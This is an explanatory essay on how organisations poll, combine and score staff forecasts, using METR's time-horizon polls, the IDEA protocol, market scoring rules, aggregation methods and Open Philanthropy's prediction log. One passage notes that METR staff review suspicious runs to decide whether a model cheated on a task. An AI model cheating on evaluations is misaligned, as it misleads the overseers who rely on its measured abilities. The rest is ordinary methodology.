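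The median is rough because twelve people answered the 16-hour question and only ten answered the 32-hour one. Assuming those ten answered both, their implied median depends on what the other two said. If the other two each gave 95% for 16 hours, the ten averaged about 63% and their median is 21 hours. If the other two each gave 30%, the ten averaged about 76% and their median is 23 hours. The difference is small, but it could be larger if some of the ten had skipped the 16-hour question. An organiser can avoid the problem by using only people who answered both, or by asking each person for a median directly, but would still have to decide how best to average the answers.

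It also helps to convert the result into a rate of growth, so that respondents can check whether they believe their answers. A commenter on the poll pointed out that 20 hours was nearly three doublings above the 2 hours 42 minutes that METR had measured for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Reaching 22 hours by the end of 2026 meant doubling about every four and a half months, when many people still quoted a doubling time of seven months.

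### Conditional questions

The 68% assumed that METR would still report a comparable number. On average, staff gave this about a 60% chance. The probability that METR would report a number and that it would be above 16 hours was therefore

0.68 × 0.60 ≈ 0.41

The same calculation gives about 17% for 32 hours. Quoting the 68% without its condition makes the staff sound fairly confident of a result they thought less likely than not.

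Even the 41% is approximate, because multiplying two averages isn't the same as averaging each person's own product. Suppose half the staff gave 80% for METR reporting a number and 90% for that number passing 16 hours, while the other half gave 40% and 46%. The averages are the same as in the poll, but the average of the individual products is 45%. If the two halves swapped their answers about 16 hours, it would be 36%. Multiplying each person's answers before averaging takes very little extra work.

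The condition is also connected to the event, because the faster AI improves, the sooner METR runs out of hard enough tasks and the more likely it is to stop reporting a number. The question would therefore be cancelled in some of the futures with the fastest progress. This means the 68% is not quite a forecast of what AI will be able to do, since an employee could have been 80% sure that models would manage 16-hour tasks and still have given a lower answer to Jurkovic's question.

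This matters more when an organisation uses conditional questions to make a decision. Suppose an AI developer asks staff for the probability of a serious incident if it launches a model in March, and again if it waits until June. Staff may give a higher probability for June even if they all think waiting is safer, because the developer would probably wait only if testing had found something wrong. If managers want to know the effect of waiting, they should ask staff to imagine that a coin toss decides the date.

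### What happened to the poll

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker with a measurement of "at least 16 hours". The same day, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

The entry didn't strictly settle whether the time horizon had surpassed 16 hours, since "at least 16" includes exactly 16. The same result would have counted for the top bracket in Manifold's February market, which was 16 hours or more, if the model had been released in time. A settler might fairly have said yes to Jurkovic's question, because the true value was unlikely to be exactly 16. But waiting made more sense, because METR had just warned people not to rely on measurements in that range and the question had almost eight months left to run. The entry gave no useful answer on 32 hours.

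METR's tracker had no newer entry at the start of September. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, the update includes a new version of the time-horizon plot, with tasks that take people far longer than the old ones and some that are more open-ended.

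This is the obvious source for settling both questions. METR had said publicly that it was trying to build longer tasks, so the respondents presumably expected a change of this kind, and it seems fair to call the new measure analogous. Someone settling the questions strictly could still object that open-ended tasks make it a different measure. If the new measure counts, the 16-hour question is very likely to settle as yes, given the May result and the continued progress since.

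The 32-hour question is harder to answer. Naam reproduces an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd derived this from Anthropic's index of model capabilities, so it can't settle a question about what METR reports. The 32-hour threshold also falls inside his range.

A tighter version of the 16-hour question might have been:

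> Will METR's central estimate of the 50% time horizon be 16 hours or more for any AI model released to the public by 31 December 2026? The answer will be based on the figures METR has published by 31 March 2027, ignoring later corrections. "At least 16 hours" counts as yes. If METR has changed its tasks, the new figures apply, provided they still measure how long the tasks that a model completes half the time take humans. If METR publishes no such figure for any model released in 2026, the question will be cancelled. A named colleague who has not made a forecast will decide the answer.

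### Polls about AGI

Careful wording helps less when nobody can observe the event directly. Jurkovic's earlier poll of METR staff defined AGI as AI that could automate 95% of the fully remote jobs that existed in 2023. Fixing the year was a good idea, because otherwise the list of jobs would change as AI took over some of them. But a job can be automatable long before anyone automates it, and no agency publishes the share of jobs that AI could do.

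One reader of Jurkovic's results objected that people disagree about how hard remote jobs are. Some think many of these jobs are basically worthless and AI could already do them, while others think they involve much more than is obvious. Two employees could therefore expect the same AI systems in 2029 and still give dates years apart. The reader also thought the definition left out many important areas, such as AI-assisted research and abilities relevant to national security, and suggested asking when AI would substantially speed up AI research. That question would be closer to METR's work, but the reader admitted that it is not clear how to define such a speedup, and staff could argue just as long about what counts as "substantially".

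The dates were ambiguous too. When someone asked for more than the headline result, Jurkovic guessed that about 80% of METR's employees had "sub 2030" medians, which could mean before the end of 2030 or before it began. Another reader asked whether he had collected people's actual dates or only whether they fell before or after 2030. Actual dates are much more useful, because a before-or-after answer would stay the same if someone's date moved from 2029 last year to 2027 now.

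Years earlier, OpenAI's employees voted annually on when AGI would arrive, according to *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020), an article in MIT Technology Review. Half of them thought it likely within 15 years, or by about 2035, though their estimates differed widely. Hao reports that people mostly saw the vote as a fun way to bond. An annual vote can still be a valuable record if the definition of AGI stays the same and the organiser tracks who answered. Otherwise, a change in the result may only mean that the company has hired new people.

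### Forecasting a number your employer produces

METR's staff were forecasting a number that METR produces. They choose which models to test and what software to run them with, repair broken tasks, and review suspicious runs to decide whether a model cheated. METR publishes a result only when it has an estimate it considers reliable. These choices can all affect the number or when it appears.

Jurkovic co-wrote the original time-horizon paper and contributed to the November update. On METR's website in February 2026, he described new measurements made with different software. Nothing suggests that he or anyone else at METR has adjusted a result to suit a forecast, and they had little reason to, since the poll was casual. Unintentional bias is probably the bigger risk. A researcher who has forecast 25 hours may look harder for mistakes in a result of 10 hours than in one of 24. Prizes or a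 public leaderboard would make this bias worse.

Being involved also gives staff knowledge, but perhaps less about AI progress than outsiders assume. The METR employee who wrote for Planned Obsolescence started from the published trend, which pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and raised the estimate to 24 because recent progress might have been faster. An outsider could have done the same, but METR's staff clearly knew more about whether the longer tasks would be ready in time, so their 60% may deserve more trust than their 68%.

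The conflict is worse when staff opinion is the measurement. In one part of the November update, AI models designed new evaluations and METR researchers scored them. According to Newsroom America, METR's employees considered none of them useful. If those employees had forecast the result, they could have made their forecasts come true through their scoring. An organisation that wants such a forecast should have people who made no prediction score the designs, preferably without knowing which ones came from AI.

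METR publishes the analysis code and data for its time horizons, so outsiders such as Fithian can recompute the results, although ErnestScribbler had to ask for further data to test one possible bias. Other organisations can at least decide how they will analyse the results before staff forecast them. Leaving out everyone who works on the measurement would remove the conflict of interest, but it would also exclude many of the best-informed people, which matters in a poll of only twelve. It is better to let them answer, record who they are, and report their average separately.

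## Collecting estimates and combining them

A simple staff poll, like Jurkovic's at METR, collects one number from each person and averages the answers. If one respondent has misread the question, or knows something the others don't, the average won't show it. The Delphi method can reveal this, because people see each other's anonymous answers and reasons before they revise their own.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a version of Delphi with two rounds and a discussion between the rounds. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018), Hemming, Walshe and colleagues ran it by email on 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef. One question was how many coral-eating crown-of-thorns starfish observers would count per two-minute tow at Rib Reef in 2016.

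Participants first investigated each question alone. They gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best estimate, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. Earlier research had found that this format reduces overconfidence. For a yes-or-no question, an organiser can ask for the lowest and highest plausible probabilities and a best estimate.

The facilitator then sent each group its members' estimates and comments, and asked those with the highest and lowest estimates to explain their reasoning. The groups discussed the estimates by email for ten days. One participant noticed that they had written 60 when they meant 0.6. Another had been wrong about where the reef was and lowered their best guess to 4; the true figure turned out to be 0.14.

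Finally, everyone sent in a second private estimate, and the researchers averaged these. Nobody had to agree with the group, and 13 of the 58 people in the second round left their estimates unchanged.

Meeting in person is quicker. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023), participants spent about 15 minutes on each question alone and another 15 discussing it. At that rate, a dozen staff would spend a combined six hours on a single question. Filling the group with senior people also doesn't seem necessary, since neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy in the reef study.

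### What discussion adds

Wintle and colleagues gave 25 people, mostly graduate students and early-career psychologists, 25 published findings from social science. For each finding, participants estimated the probability that a repeat of the study would get the same result. Their Brier scores (lower is better) ranged from 0.127 to 0.251 before discussion and fell by 0.03 on average after it. Of the 625 estimates, 254 improved, 121 got worse and 250 stayed the same. Those that improved moved by 13 points and those that got worse moved by 11, so discussion sometimes made estimates much worse.

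The study had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without talking. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the extra time to think.

Individual scores can also improve without helping the organisation. Suppose two colleagues say 20% and 60%, talk it over, and both settle on 40%. Their average Brier score improves whether or not the event happens, but their average forecast is still 40%, so an organisation that uses only the average gains nothing. Hemming and colleagues found that group estimates improved in the second round too, which is more encouraging because it suggests that the discussion brought out new information or corrected mistakes.

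In the reef study, averaging participants' estimates reduced error even before any discussion. The typical group's error was about a quarter smaller than the typical individual's, measured on a logarithmic scale. But averaging did not reduce overconfidence. Ranges that were supposed to contain the truth 80% of the time contained it only 69% of the time, for both groups and individuals.

### Getting a price from a few traders

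Google's first market, Prophit, left its traders to find their own counterparties, and one employee wrote a trading robot that took part in about half of all trades (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008, *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*). A firm with twenty traders would do better to provide an automated market maker, software that always offers a price.

Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes a market maker that works even with a single trader. A trader can change the price of each outcome to whatever they think is right. When the question settles, their profit is

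b × ln(new price / old price)

where both prices are for the outcome that occurred, and b is a number the organiser chooses. The profit is negative if the trader lowered that price.

Suppose b is 100, the price of "yes" is 50%, and an employee thinks the probability is 60%. She buys "yes" shares, each of which pays one unit if the event happens. To move the price to 60%, she needs

100 × ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 40.5 shares

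and they cost her

100 × ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 22.3 units

She pays about 0.55 units a share on average, because the price rises as she buys. If the event happens, she receives 40.5 units, for a profit of about 18.2. If it doesn't, she loses the 22.3 units she paid. If she is right that the probability is 60%, her expected profit is about 2 units. It would be only about 1.5 if she stopped at 55% or went on to 65%, so she does best by setting the price at the probability she believes. This is true for the same reason that honest forecasts get the best expected Brier score, except that her payoff depends on how her forecast compares with the previous trader's.

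The organiser pays for this with a subsidy that has a fixed upper limit. Each trader's gain or loss is measured from the price left by the previous trader, so the organiser's total cost depends only on the opening and final prices. For a yes-or-no question that opens at 50%, the organiser can lose at most 100 × ln 2, or about 69 units, however many people trade. The subsidy also gives well-informed staff a reason to take part, because they can profit without a less informed colleague having to lose.

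The hard part is choosing b. When b is 100, an employee who spends 100 units can push the price from 50% to 82%. When b is 1,000, the same amount moves it only to 55%. A low b lets one overconfident person set the price, while with a high b, someone with important news may not be able to move it much. An organiser should probably choose b so that several people have to agree before the price gets close to 0% or 100%.

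### Markets against polls

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) reports the largest experiment comparing markets with polls. More than 2,400 people forecast 261 world events over two seasons of a tournament. They were randomly assigned either to trade in a market or to state probabilities in a poll, alone or in a team. In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the poll answers.

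The tournament's most accurate forecasts came from polling teams of up to 15 people and combining their answers with a statistical algorithm. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* reports that the algorithm used each person's track record. A new internal programme has no track records, so it has to start with something like the simple mean, which was less accurate than the market. But a market with twenty employees might also be less accurate than the tournament's. Traders in the tournament bet against each other, so the experiment didn't test Hanson's market maker.

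Research on whether scientific findings hold up has found similar results on a smaller scale. Wintle and colleagues list four earlier projects that used both a market and a survey to forecast the same questions. In two of them, the market's forecasts were on the right side of 50% for more studies than the survey's were (71% to 58%, and 75% to 67%). In the other two, the methods tied. Survey averages tended to be less extreme, which makes them less accurate when the group is mostly right.

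An organisation that already runs a prediction market can get some of the benefits of a poll with little extra effort by asking traders to state a probability when they bet. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, found that combining these stated probabilities with market prices gave more accurate forecasts than the prices alone.

### Mean, median or geometric mean

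Suppose five employees give probabilities of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 70%. Their mean is 29% and their median is 20%. A third option, the geometric mean of odds, gives 23%. To calculate it, the organiser converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root, and converts the result back into a probability.

The three methods react very differently to a single extreme answer:

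| Method | Original answers | If the 5% were 0.1% | If the 70% were 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 29% | 28% | 35% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 23% | 12% | 39% |

The mean is a good default because its Brier score is never worse than the average of the individuals' scores. On any question, it equals that average minus the variance of their answers. If the event in the example doesn't happen, the five employees score 0.141 on average, while their mean scores 0.084. If it does happen, the figures are 0.561 and 0.504. The gain is 0.056 either way. The median can do worse than the employees' average, as it would here if the event happened, when its 20% would score 0.64.

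The median is safer when some answers may be mistakes, such as a 60 that should have been 0.6. It also suits polls open to anyone in the company, where a few people may not have read the question carefully or may want to skew the result.

The geometric mean of odds is better than the arithmetic mean when respondents have good reasons for extreme answers. Someone who has seen a project's signed cancellation may be justified in putting its chances at 0.1% rather than 5%. That is a fiftyfold difference, but it hardly changes the arithmetic mean. Using the geometric mean of odds can be dangerous in safety questions, however. If four employees put the chance of a serious accident at 0.1% and a fifth says 20%, the arithmetic mean is about 4% and the geometric mean of odds is 0.3%. The fifth may be the only one who has seen the problem, and the arithmetic mean gives that warning more weight. Organisers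 who use odds also have to ban answers of exactly 0% and 100%, since a single such answer would determine the result.

All three methods can be too cautious when people have different evidence. If five employees each say 80% for five unrelated reasons, the right answer is probably well above 80%. Forecasters sometimes correct for this by "extremising", or pushing the combined probability away from 50%. They need many settled questions to work out how far to push it. If the five employees have all read the same memo, there may be no reason to adjust the combined probability.

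The organiser should choose the method before anyone answers. Otherwise, they could report anything from 20% to 29% for these five answers and defend it.

### Why sixteen colleagues count for about three

Suppose 16 people's estimates are each typically off by 20 percentage points. If their errors are unrelated, many of them cancel, and the average is typically off by only 5 points. Colleagues' errors tend to be related, because they read the same documents and talk to the same people. If the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, then n people are worth only

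n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

people with unrelated errors. The denominator is how many times larger the variance of the average becomes because of the correlation. For 16 respondents, the number that Anthropic surveyed about Claude Opus 4.6, and a correlation of 0.3, this gives

16 / (1 + 15 × 0.3) ≈ 2.9

The average is then typically off by about 12 points. Asking more colleagues hardly helps, since a hundred of them would be only as informative as 3.3 people with independent errors, and no number of them could match more than 3.4. Drawing on separate groups helps more. If the 16 came from two groups of eight, and one group's errors were unrelated to the other's, they would be as informative as about five independent people. The 0.3 is only an illustration, and an organisation would need dozens of settled questions to estimate its own figure.

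Wintle and colleagues describe a case of shared error in cancer research. Experts forecast whether five laboratory findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the experiments. Although 73% of their forecasts favoured success, none of the findings held up. Five findings are too few to show much about the experts' general ability, but surveying more people with the same optimism would not have corrected the error.

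The best evidence of how colleagues come to think alike is from Google. Cowgill and colleagues matched the bets of 1,463 Prophit traders with records of where they sat. An employee was 12% to 20% more likely to be on the same side of a trade if a colleague ten feet away had bet on that outcome. The similarity fell with distance on the same floor, and employees on different floors of a building bet no more alike than employees in different cities.

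Sitting near each other appears to have made Google employees bet alike. US employees moved desks about every 90 days, so the researchers could check whether Google had simply seated like-minded people together. Employees' bets resembled those of their current neighbours and of people who had sat near them three months earlier, but bore little resemblance to those of people who would sit near them three months later. Working relationships mattered less than seating, and friendships hardly mattered at all.

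Neighbours who bet alike can be sharing accurate news as well as errors. Either way, the second neighbour's bet adds less information than the first. The study covered many topics outside employees' main work, which people may mostly hear about from whoever sits nearby. The effect could be weaker for questions that staff study as their main work.

Some influences bias forecasts across the whole company at once. Prophit's optimistic bias was about 4 percentage points larger the day after Google's shares rose by 2%. An organiser can avoid some of this bias by not polling people just after a funding round or a successful launch. It also helps to record everyone's first estimate before they discuss the question. Discussion can make errors smaller but also more alike, so agreement after discussion is much weaker evidence than the same agreement before it.

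### Fear, prizes and missing answers

An employee who expects a project to be late may not want to write that next to their name if their manager set the deadline. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used the IDEA protocol to identify emerging issues, kept scores anonymous in both rounds so that peer pressure would not distort them. But with complete anonymity, nobody can ask respondents what they meant or keep a record of who is accurate. Participants in the reef study chose code names, which is a good compromise if someone outside management holds the list matching code names to people.

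It is hard to tell from a single poll whether fear is affecting people's answers. One test is to give a random half of the staff a form with their name on it and the other half an anonymous one. If the named answers are consistently more favourable to the company's plans, people are probably hiding their real views. With a dozen respondents, the test would need many questions to distinguish the difference from chance. Another possible sign of fear is that second-round answers move towards the manager's estimate when the group's median is elsewhere.

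Another sign is optimism limited to the company's own work. In Prophit, prices were too optimistic about things employees controlled, such as whether a project would finish on time, but not about demand for products or outside news. New employees were especially likely to bet on good outcomes, so enthusiasm may explain this optimism better than fear does.

Prizes encourage people to take part, but a prize for first place rewards exaggeration. Suppose ten employees all believe that an event has a 60% chance, and nine of them say so. The tenth can win outright 60% of the time by answering 100%. As people exaggerate, answers near 0 and 100% become more common, especially from people who are behind as a contest nears its end. Google reduced the problem by turning each trader's play money into raffle tickets every quarter. A trader who doubled their winnings roughly doubled their chance of a prize,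 so there was no special reward for coming first. The prizes were worth about $25 to $100 per active trader.

A low response rate matters most when the people who answer differ from those who don't. At Google, 6,425 employees had Prophit accounts but only 1,463 traded. The traders were more likely than other staff to be programmers, to subscribe to email lists about poker or investing, and to sit near the centre of the main campus. An organiser can check for such differences by comparing respondents with the staff list, team by team. If people who answer only after two reminders give noticeably different probabilities, those who never answered may well differ too.

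People also drop out between rounds. Hemming and colleagues invited 305 people, of whom 76 answered the first round and 58 the second. If the employee who said 5% in the earlier example skipped the second round, the mean would rise from 29% to 35% even if everyone else repeated their first estimate. A fair comparison between rounds includes only the people who answered both.

### Adding an AI model's forecast

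An organiser can also ask a language model the same question at almost no cost. Including its answer is more likely to improve the average the more accurate the model is and the less its errors resemble the staff's.

*Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* compared Google's PaLM 2 with the Gleangen crowd in 2024. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how misleading a single score can be. It covered 78 events that were still open on 1 August 2022, just after PaLM 2's training data ended, and excluded questions about Google itself, on which employees would have had an unfair advantage. PaLM 2 had the better (lower) Brier score, 0.122 to the crowd's 0.133. But most of the events didn't happen, which favoured PaLM 2's low probabilities. When events that happened and events that didn't had equal weight, the crowd did better, with 0.175 to PaLM 2's 0.196.

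The equal weighting is somewhat unfair to the model, because it penalizes a forecaster who correctly expects most events not to happen. The published scores imply that only about a quarter of the events happened, and PaLM 2's average probability was 25%, against 33% for the crowd. Reversing the questions gave better evidence of a flaw in the model. When the researchers also asked PaLM 2 for the probability that each event would not happen, the two answers added up to about 86% on average instead of 100%. PaLM 2 therefore tended to give low numbers however they phrased the question. Anyone considering a model as a forecaster can easily repeat this test.

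By late 2025, AI forecasters were much better. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater that works rather like a Delphi poll. Several copies of a language model search the news and make forecasts independently. Another copy looks for points where they disagree and runs more searches to settle them. On ForecastBench, a standard set of forecasting questions, the system's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. On 1,610 harder questions from a prediction market, it did slightly worse than the market prices, but its forecasts combined with the prices were more accurate than the prices alone.

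Bridgewater was assessing its own system, and tests on past events can overstate a model's accuracy if it accidentally had access to the outcomes. Alur and colleagues screened for such leaks and got similar results in a smaller test on markets that were still open. These results and Alexander's more favourable assessment in 2026 concern public questions, so they don't show that a model could replace employees in answering a question about their own unreleased product.

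The Bridgewater system also had a different bias from PaLM 2's. Its models' forecasts tended to be too close to 50%, perhaps 60% when 85% was right, and the researchers corrected this by extremising, which moves forecasts away from 50%. An organisation should therefore score each model on its own settled questions and not assume that a correction for one model will suit another. Averaging many runs of the same model removes random variation, which Alur and colleagues found to be large, but not a bias that all the runs share.

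A model whose errors differ from the staff's can deserve more weight than one employee. Suppose it is as accurate as a typical employee and its errors are unrelated to the staff's. If shared errors make the average of 16 employees only as accurate as that of 2.9 independent people, the model should get about a quarter of the total weight, whereas counting it as a seventeenth respondent would give it 6%. This no longer holds if employees consult the model before they answer, because their average then already reflects its forecast. It is best to record the model's forecast before the poll opens and show it to staff only after they have given their first estimates. If those estimates still cluster around the model's number, some staff probably consulted it before answering.

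Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, propose a Delphi poll of language models instead of human experts. The poll would estimate how likely each step is to hold in a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe. They see this as easier to repeat and check than a human panel. But in their seven-part example, each part needed a probability of 99.3% for the whole argument to reach 95%. Alur and colleagues found that models often give a probability of 95% even when the outcome is certain. Seven probabilities of 95% multiply to about 70%, so a panel of models could make a sound safety case look weak if its answers weren't corrected.

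## Recording forecasts and scoring them

Alur and colleagues could correct their models' forecasts only because they knew what the models had forecast before and what had happened. An organisation needs the same kind of record for its staff, complete enough for someone who wasn't involved to work out the scores again. If an AI developer asks an engineer when a model will launch, the record might look like this:

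| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact wording | The company will release the model to paying customers by 31 March 2027 |
| First forecast | 70%, from engineer 14, on 11 January |
| Information available | Training has finished, but safety tests have not started |
| Main reason | The last two models took seven weeks to test |
| Source and date for settling | The company's public release notes, on 1 April |
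| Who settles it | A named colleague who made no forecast |
| Revision | 45%, on 20 February, after the model failed a test |
| Outcome | No, entered on 1 April |

The engineer should add the 45% and keep the 70% on record. The first forecast has a Brier score of 0.49 and the revision 0.20, and both are worth knowing. If only the latest forecast counted, the engineer could enter 1% on 30 March, too late to help anyone, and get a nearly perfect score. It is better to score the forecast that stood on a date chosen beforehand, such as the day managers decide on the launch.

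Forecasters can easily leave out their reasons. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that recommends grants, has sometimes received forecasts without thorough explanations. This made it hard to decide how much weight to give the forecasts or to see why people disagreed, according to GiveWell's *Forecasting Research Institute* (2025).

The choice of data source can also affect whether a forecast is scored as correct. Evidence Action, a charity that GiveWell funds, monitors how many people its water chlorination programmes reach. Surveys in Kenya implied that these internal figures were too high, and GiveWell paid for independent household surveys to check its own estimates for Uganda and Malawi. A forecast that the programme would reach a certain number of people might be correct according to the charity's figures but wrong according to the independent surveys.

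A spreadsheet is enough for a small programme. Fatebook, the website Jurkovic used for his METR poll, logs the question, its settlement date, the outcome, and each person's probabilities with the time of each entry. It also calculates Brier scores and draws a calibration chart. The organiser still has to record the source, the information available, and the name of an independent person to settle the question.

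### Open Philanthropy's log

Open Philanthropy has published one of the fullest accounts of such a record. Its grant investigators write predictions in an optional table in each grant memo, with columns for the probability, event, date, eventual score and comments. Investigators see a prompt to look through the memo for expectations or worries they could turn into predictions. Most memos contain three to eight predictions.

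Once a grant is approved, staff copy the table into a Salesforce database. If the grant comes up for renewal, the investigator scores the old predictions while writing the new memo. Otherwise, the investigator scores them after they come due. The possible scores are true, false and "not assessed".

The database produces a calibration dashboard for each investigator and each team. It groups predictions by stated probability and plots how often each group came true, next to a dot for perfect calibration. A line around each result shows the range that probably contains the forecaster's true rate. The line is long for someone with few predictions, which discourages people from drawing strong conclusions from a few results.

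Open Philanthropy's investigators never have to open another app to record a forecast, which probably explains much of the log's size. But they usually score their own predictions, and they give one probability per question and don't revise it. As of 16 March 2022, the log held 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 were due. Staff had scored 743 of these as true or false and marked 115 as not assessed, and the other 487 were overdue. A further 57 had no end date. Staff can never score those as false, because the event might still happen, so counting the ones that came true would make the record look too good.

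No later scores seem to be public. In 2024 Tereick wrote that the forecasting team's internal work would be "less public", with insights published occasionally. In March 2026 Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) closed the fund that paid for outside forecasting work, but its grantmakers still often make predictions about their grants.

### Splitting the Brier score

The 743 scored predictions had an average Brier score of 0.217, a little better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Prieto gives the number that came true at each level of confidence:

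| Stated probability | Predictions | Came true | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 5 | 11% |
| Over 10% to 20% | 42 | 10 | 24% |
| Over 20% to 30% | 73 | 20 | 27% |
| Over 30% to 40% | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| Over 40% to 50% | 151 | 69 | 46% |
| Over 50% to 60% | 100 | 64 | 64% |
| Over 60% to 70% | 130 | 86 | 66% |
| Over 70% to 80% | 94 | 65 | 69% |
| Over 80% to 90% | 41 | 34 | 83% |
| Over 90% | 8 | 5 | 63% |

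These groups make it possible to split the score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

Miscalibration is the squared gap between the average probability in each group and the share that came true, averaged over all the predictions. Open Philanthropy's score was 0.004, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 6 percentage points.

Resolution measures how far each group's results differ from the overall rate, which was 51%. In the lowest group, 11% came true, a difference of 40 points. Squaring 0.40 gives 0.16, and this group held 44 of the 743 predictions, so it contributes

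0.16 × 44/743 ≈ 0.009

Adding up all ten groups gives 0.037. Higher resolution is better, which is why the formula subtracts it.

Base-rate uncertainty is the score of someone who knows the overall rate and gives it as the answer every time. At a rate of 51%, it is 0.51 × 0.49, or about 0.250. It depends only on the questions, and forecasters can't reduce it except by choosing different ones. With Open Philanthropy's figures, the formula becomes

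0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250 = 0.217

The highest possible resolution on these questions was 0.250, and the staff achieved about 15% of it. More than half of the resolution they achieved came from the 135 predictions that were either above 80% or at most 20%, though these were only 18% of all predictions.

A manager reading one of these memos can take most of the probabilities roughly at face value. If a memo gives a milestone a 75% chance, it is sensible to plan for about 70%. But the probabilities are much less useful for choosing between grants. Predictions in the 50s came true 64% of the time and those in the 70s came true 69% of the time, so a 75% prediction was only slightly more likely to come true than a 55% one. With about 100 predictions in each group, the real difference could be ten points or more, obscured by chance. A manager has much better grounds for treating two grants differently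 when their predictions are 15% and 85%.

Accuracy also varied between teams, which the average doesn't show. Open Philanthropy divides its work into focus areas, such as farm animal welfare and AI risk, and a quarter of these areas had Brier scores of 0.25 or worse. The AI team's own score would be more useful for deciding how far to trust a prediction about an AI grant, but Prieto doesn't give scores for named teams.

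### The near-certain predictions

Only five of the eight predictions above 90% came true. Eight is a small sample, but the range on Open Philanthropy's chart for this group, about 35% to 83%, still excludes 90%. If the eight events were unrelated and each had a 95% chance, five or fewer would happen about once in 170 tries. Prieto advised the typical investigator to lower predictions that feel almost certain.

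Other groups of forecasts show the same pattern. When Open Philanthropy posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader pointed out that forecasts in the two lowest probability groups came true more often than predicted, and those in the three highest came true less often. Each gap might be chance, but together they suggest that staff give probabilities too close to 0% and 100%. Open Philanthropy replied with a regression in which a 10-point rise in stated probability was associated with a rise of between 7.7 and just under 10 points in the share of forecasts that came true, compared with 10 points under perfect calibration.

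Another reader noted that a few overconfident people alone could cause this pattern, because well-calibrated forecasters seldom use extreme probabilities. If so, telling everyone to be less bold would make the well-calibrated forecasters worse. Prieto likewise recommends that investigators check their own or their team's calibration chart before adjusting their forecasts.

### What the missing scores could hide

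The 487 overdue predictions are a large gap, since staff had scored only 743. If the overdue ones had an average Brier score of 0.30, the combined score would be

(743 × 0.217 + 487 × 0.30) / 1,230 ≈ 0.25

Open Philanthropy's staff would then have done no better than someone who always said 50%. Their average would have been 0.30, which is bad, if investigators had said 72% each time and only half of the events had occurred.

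There is no particular reason to think the overdue predictions were that bad. Most were overdue because the grant was still active and might be renewed, so the delay was mainly administrative. Grants that might be renewed may even have gone better than average. If the overdue predictions had averaged 0.18, the combined score would have improved to 0.20. But Prieto warns against treating them as a random sample, and nobody can tell from the published figures which way they would move the score.

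There could also be errors among the 115 predictions marked "not assessed". Some depended on a condition that was never met or on a grant that Open Philanthropy didn't make, and leaving those out is fair. Others were too vague to settle or would have taken too long to check. Investigators may be quicker to judge a prediction too vague when it seems to have failed.

Investigators score the remaining 743 predictions themselves, which gives them a similar opportunity to improve their scores, perhaps without noticing. A 70% prediction scores 0.09 if the investigator marks it true and 0.49 if false. If investigators had marked 61 failed 70% predictions as true, about 8% of the scored predictions, correcting them would raise the overall score to 0.25.

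A second person could test for this by rescoring a random 50 predictions without seeing the first score or the stated probability. If the two scores matched every time, the real rate of disagreement would very probably be below 6%. The organiser can also follow up on a random sample of the overdue predictions. Honest answers for 50 of them would be much better evidence about the 487 than another 50 that happened to arrive with renewal memos.

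Open Philanthropy's investigators settle their own predictions because they are usually the only people in contact with the grantee. In a talk on the same data, Prieto explained that hiring outsiders to write and settle questions would be difficult because much of the information is confidential and outsiders would have to learn the background from the investigators they were meant to relieve. They might also annoy grantees by pressing them for answers. A colleague from another team would avoid some of these problems.

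### Who chooses the questions

Investigators choose what to predict, which affects the score even if they settle every question honestly. They may pick events that are easy to forecast, or leave out the ones that matter most to the grant. Open Philanthropy's longer-term predictions were about as accurate as its short-term ones, and Prieto suspects that investigators avoided distant events they found hard to predict. On PredictionBook, a website where users chose their own questions, longer-term predictions even scored better than short-term ones. In the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament whose organisers chose the questions, longer-term predictions were less accurate.

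Only 2% of Open Philanthropy's predictions were framed in terms of something going wrong, which is too few to show whether staff underestimate bad outcomes. A grantmaker or AI developer that worries about harm should require at least one prediction of this kind in each memo.

One forum reader suggested having a colleague read the memo and choose the questions, and Open Philanthropy was already trying something similar. It expected the trial to be hard to expand, because the colleague needs a lot of context and investigators have little time to provide it. But even one question from a colleague would make it harder for an investigator to leave out the main worry.

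The investigators' lack of time also helps explain the low resolution, since they usually make a prediction in seconds or minutes. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team, thought people can become well calibrated just by reflecting on how little they know. Better resolution requires gathering and weighing evidence on each question. Open Philanthropy was unsure whether the extra work was worthwhile, because calibration alone is fairly useful and investigators have many other duties.

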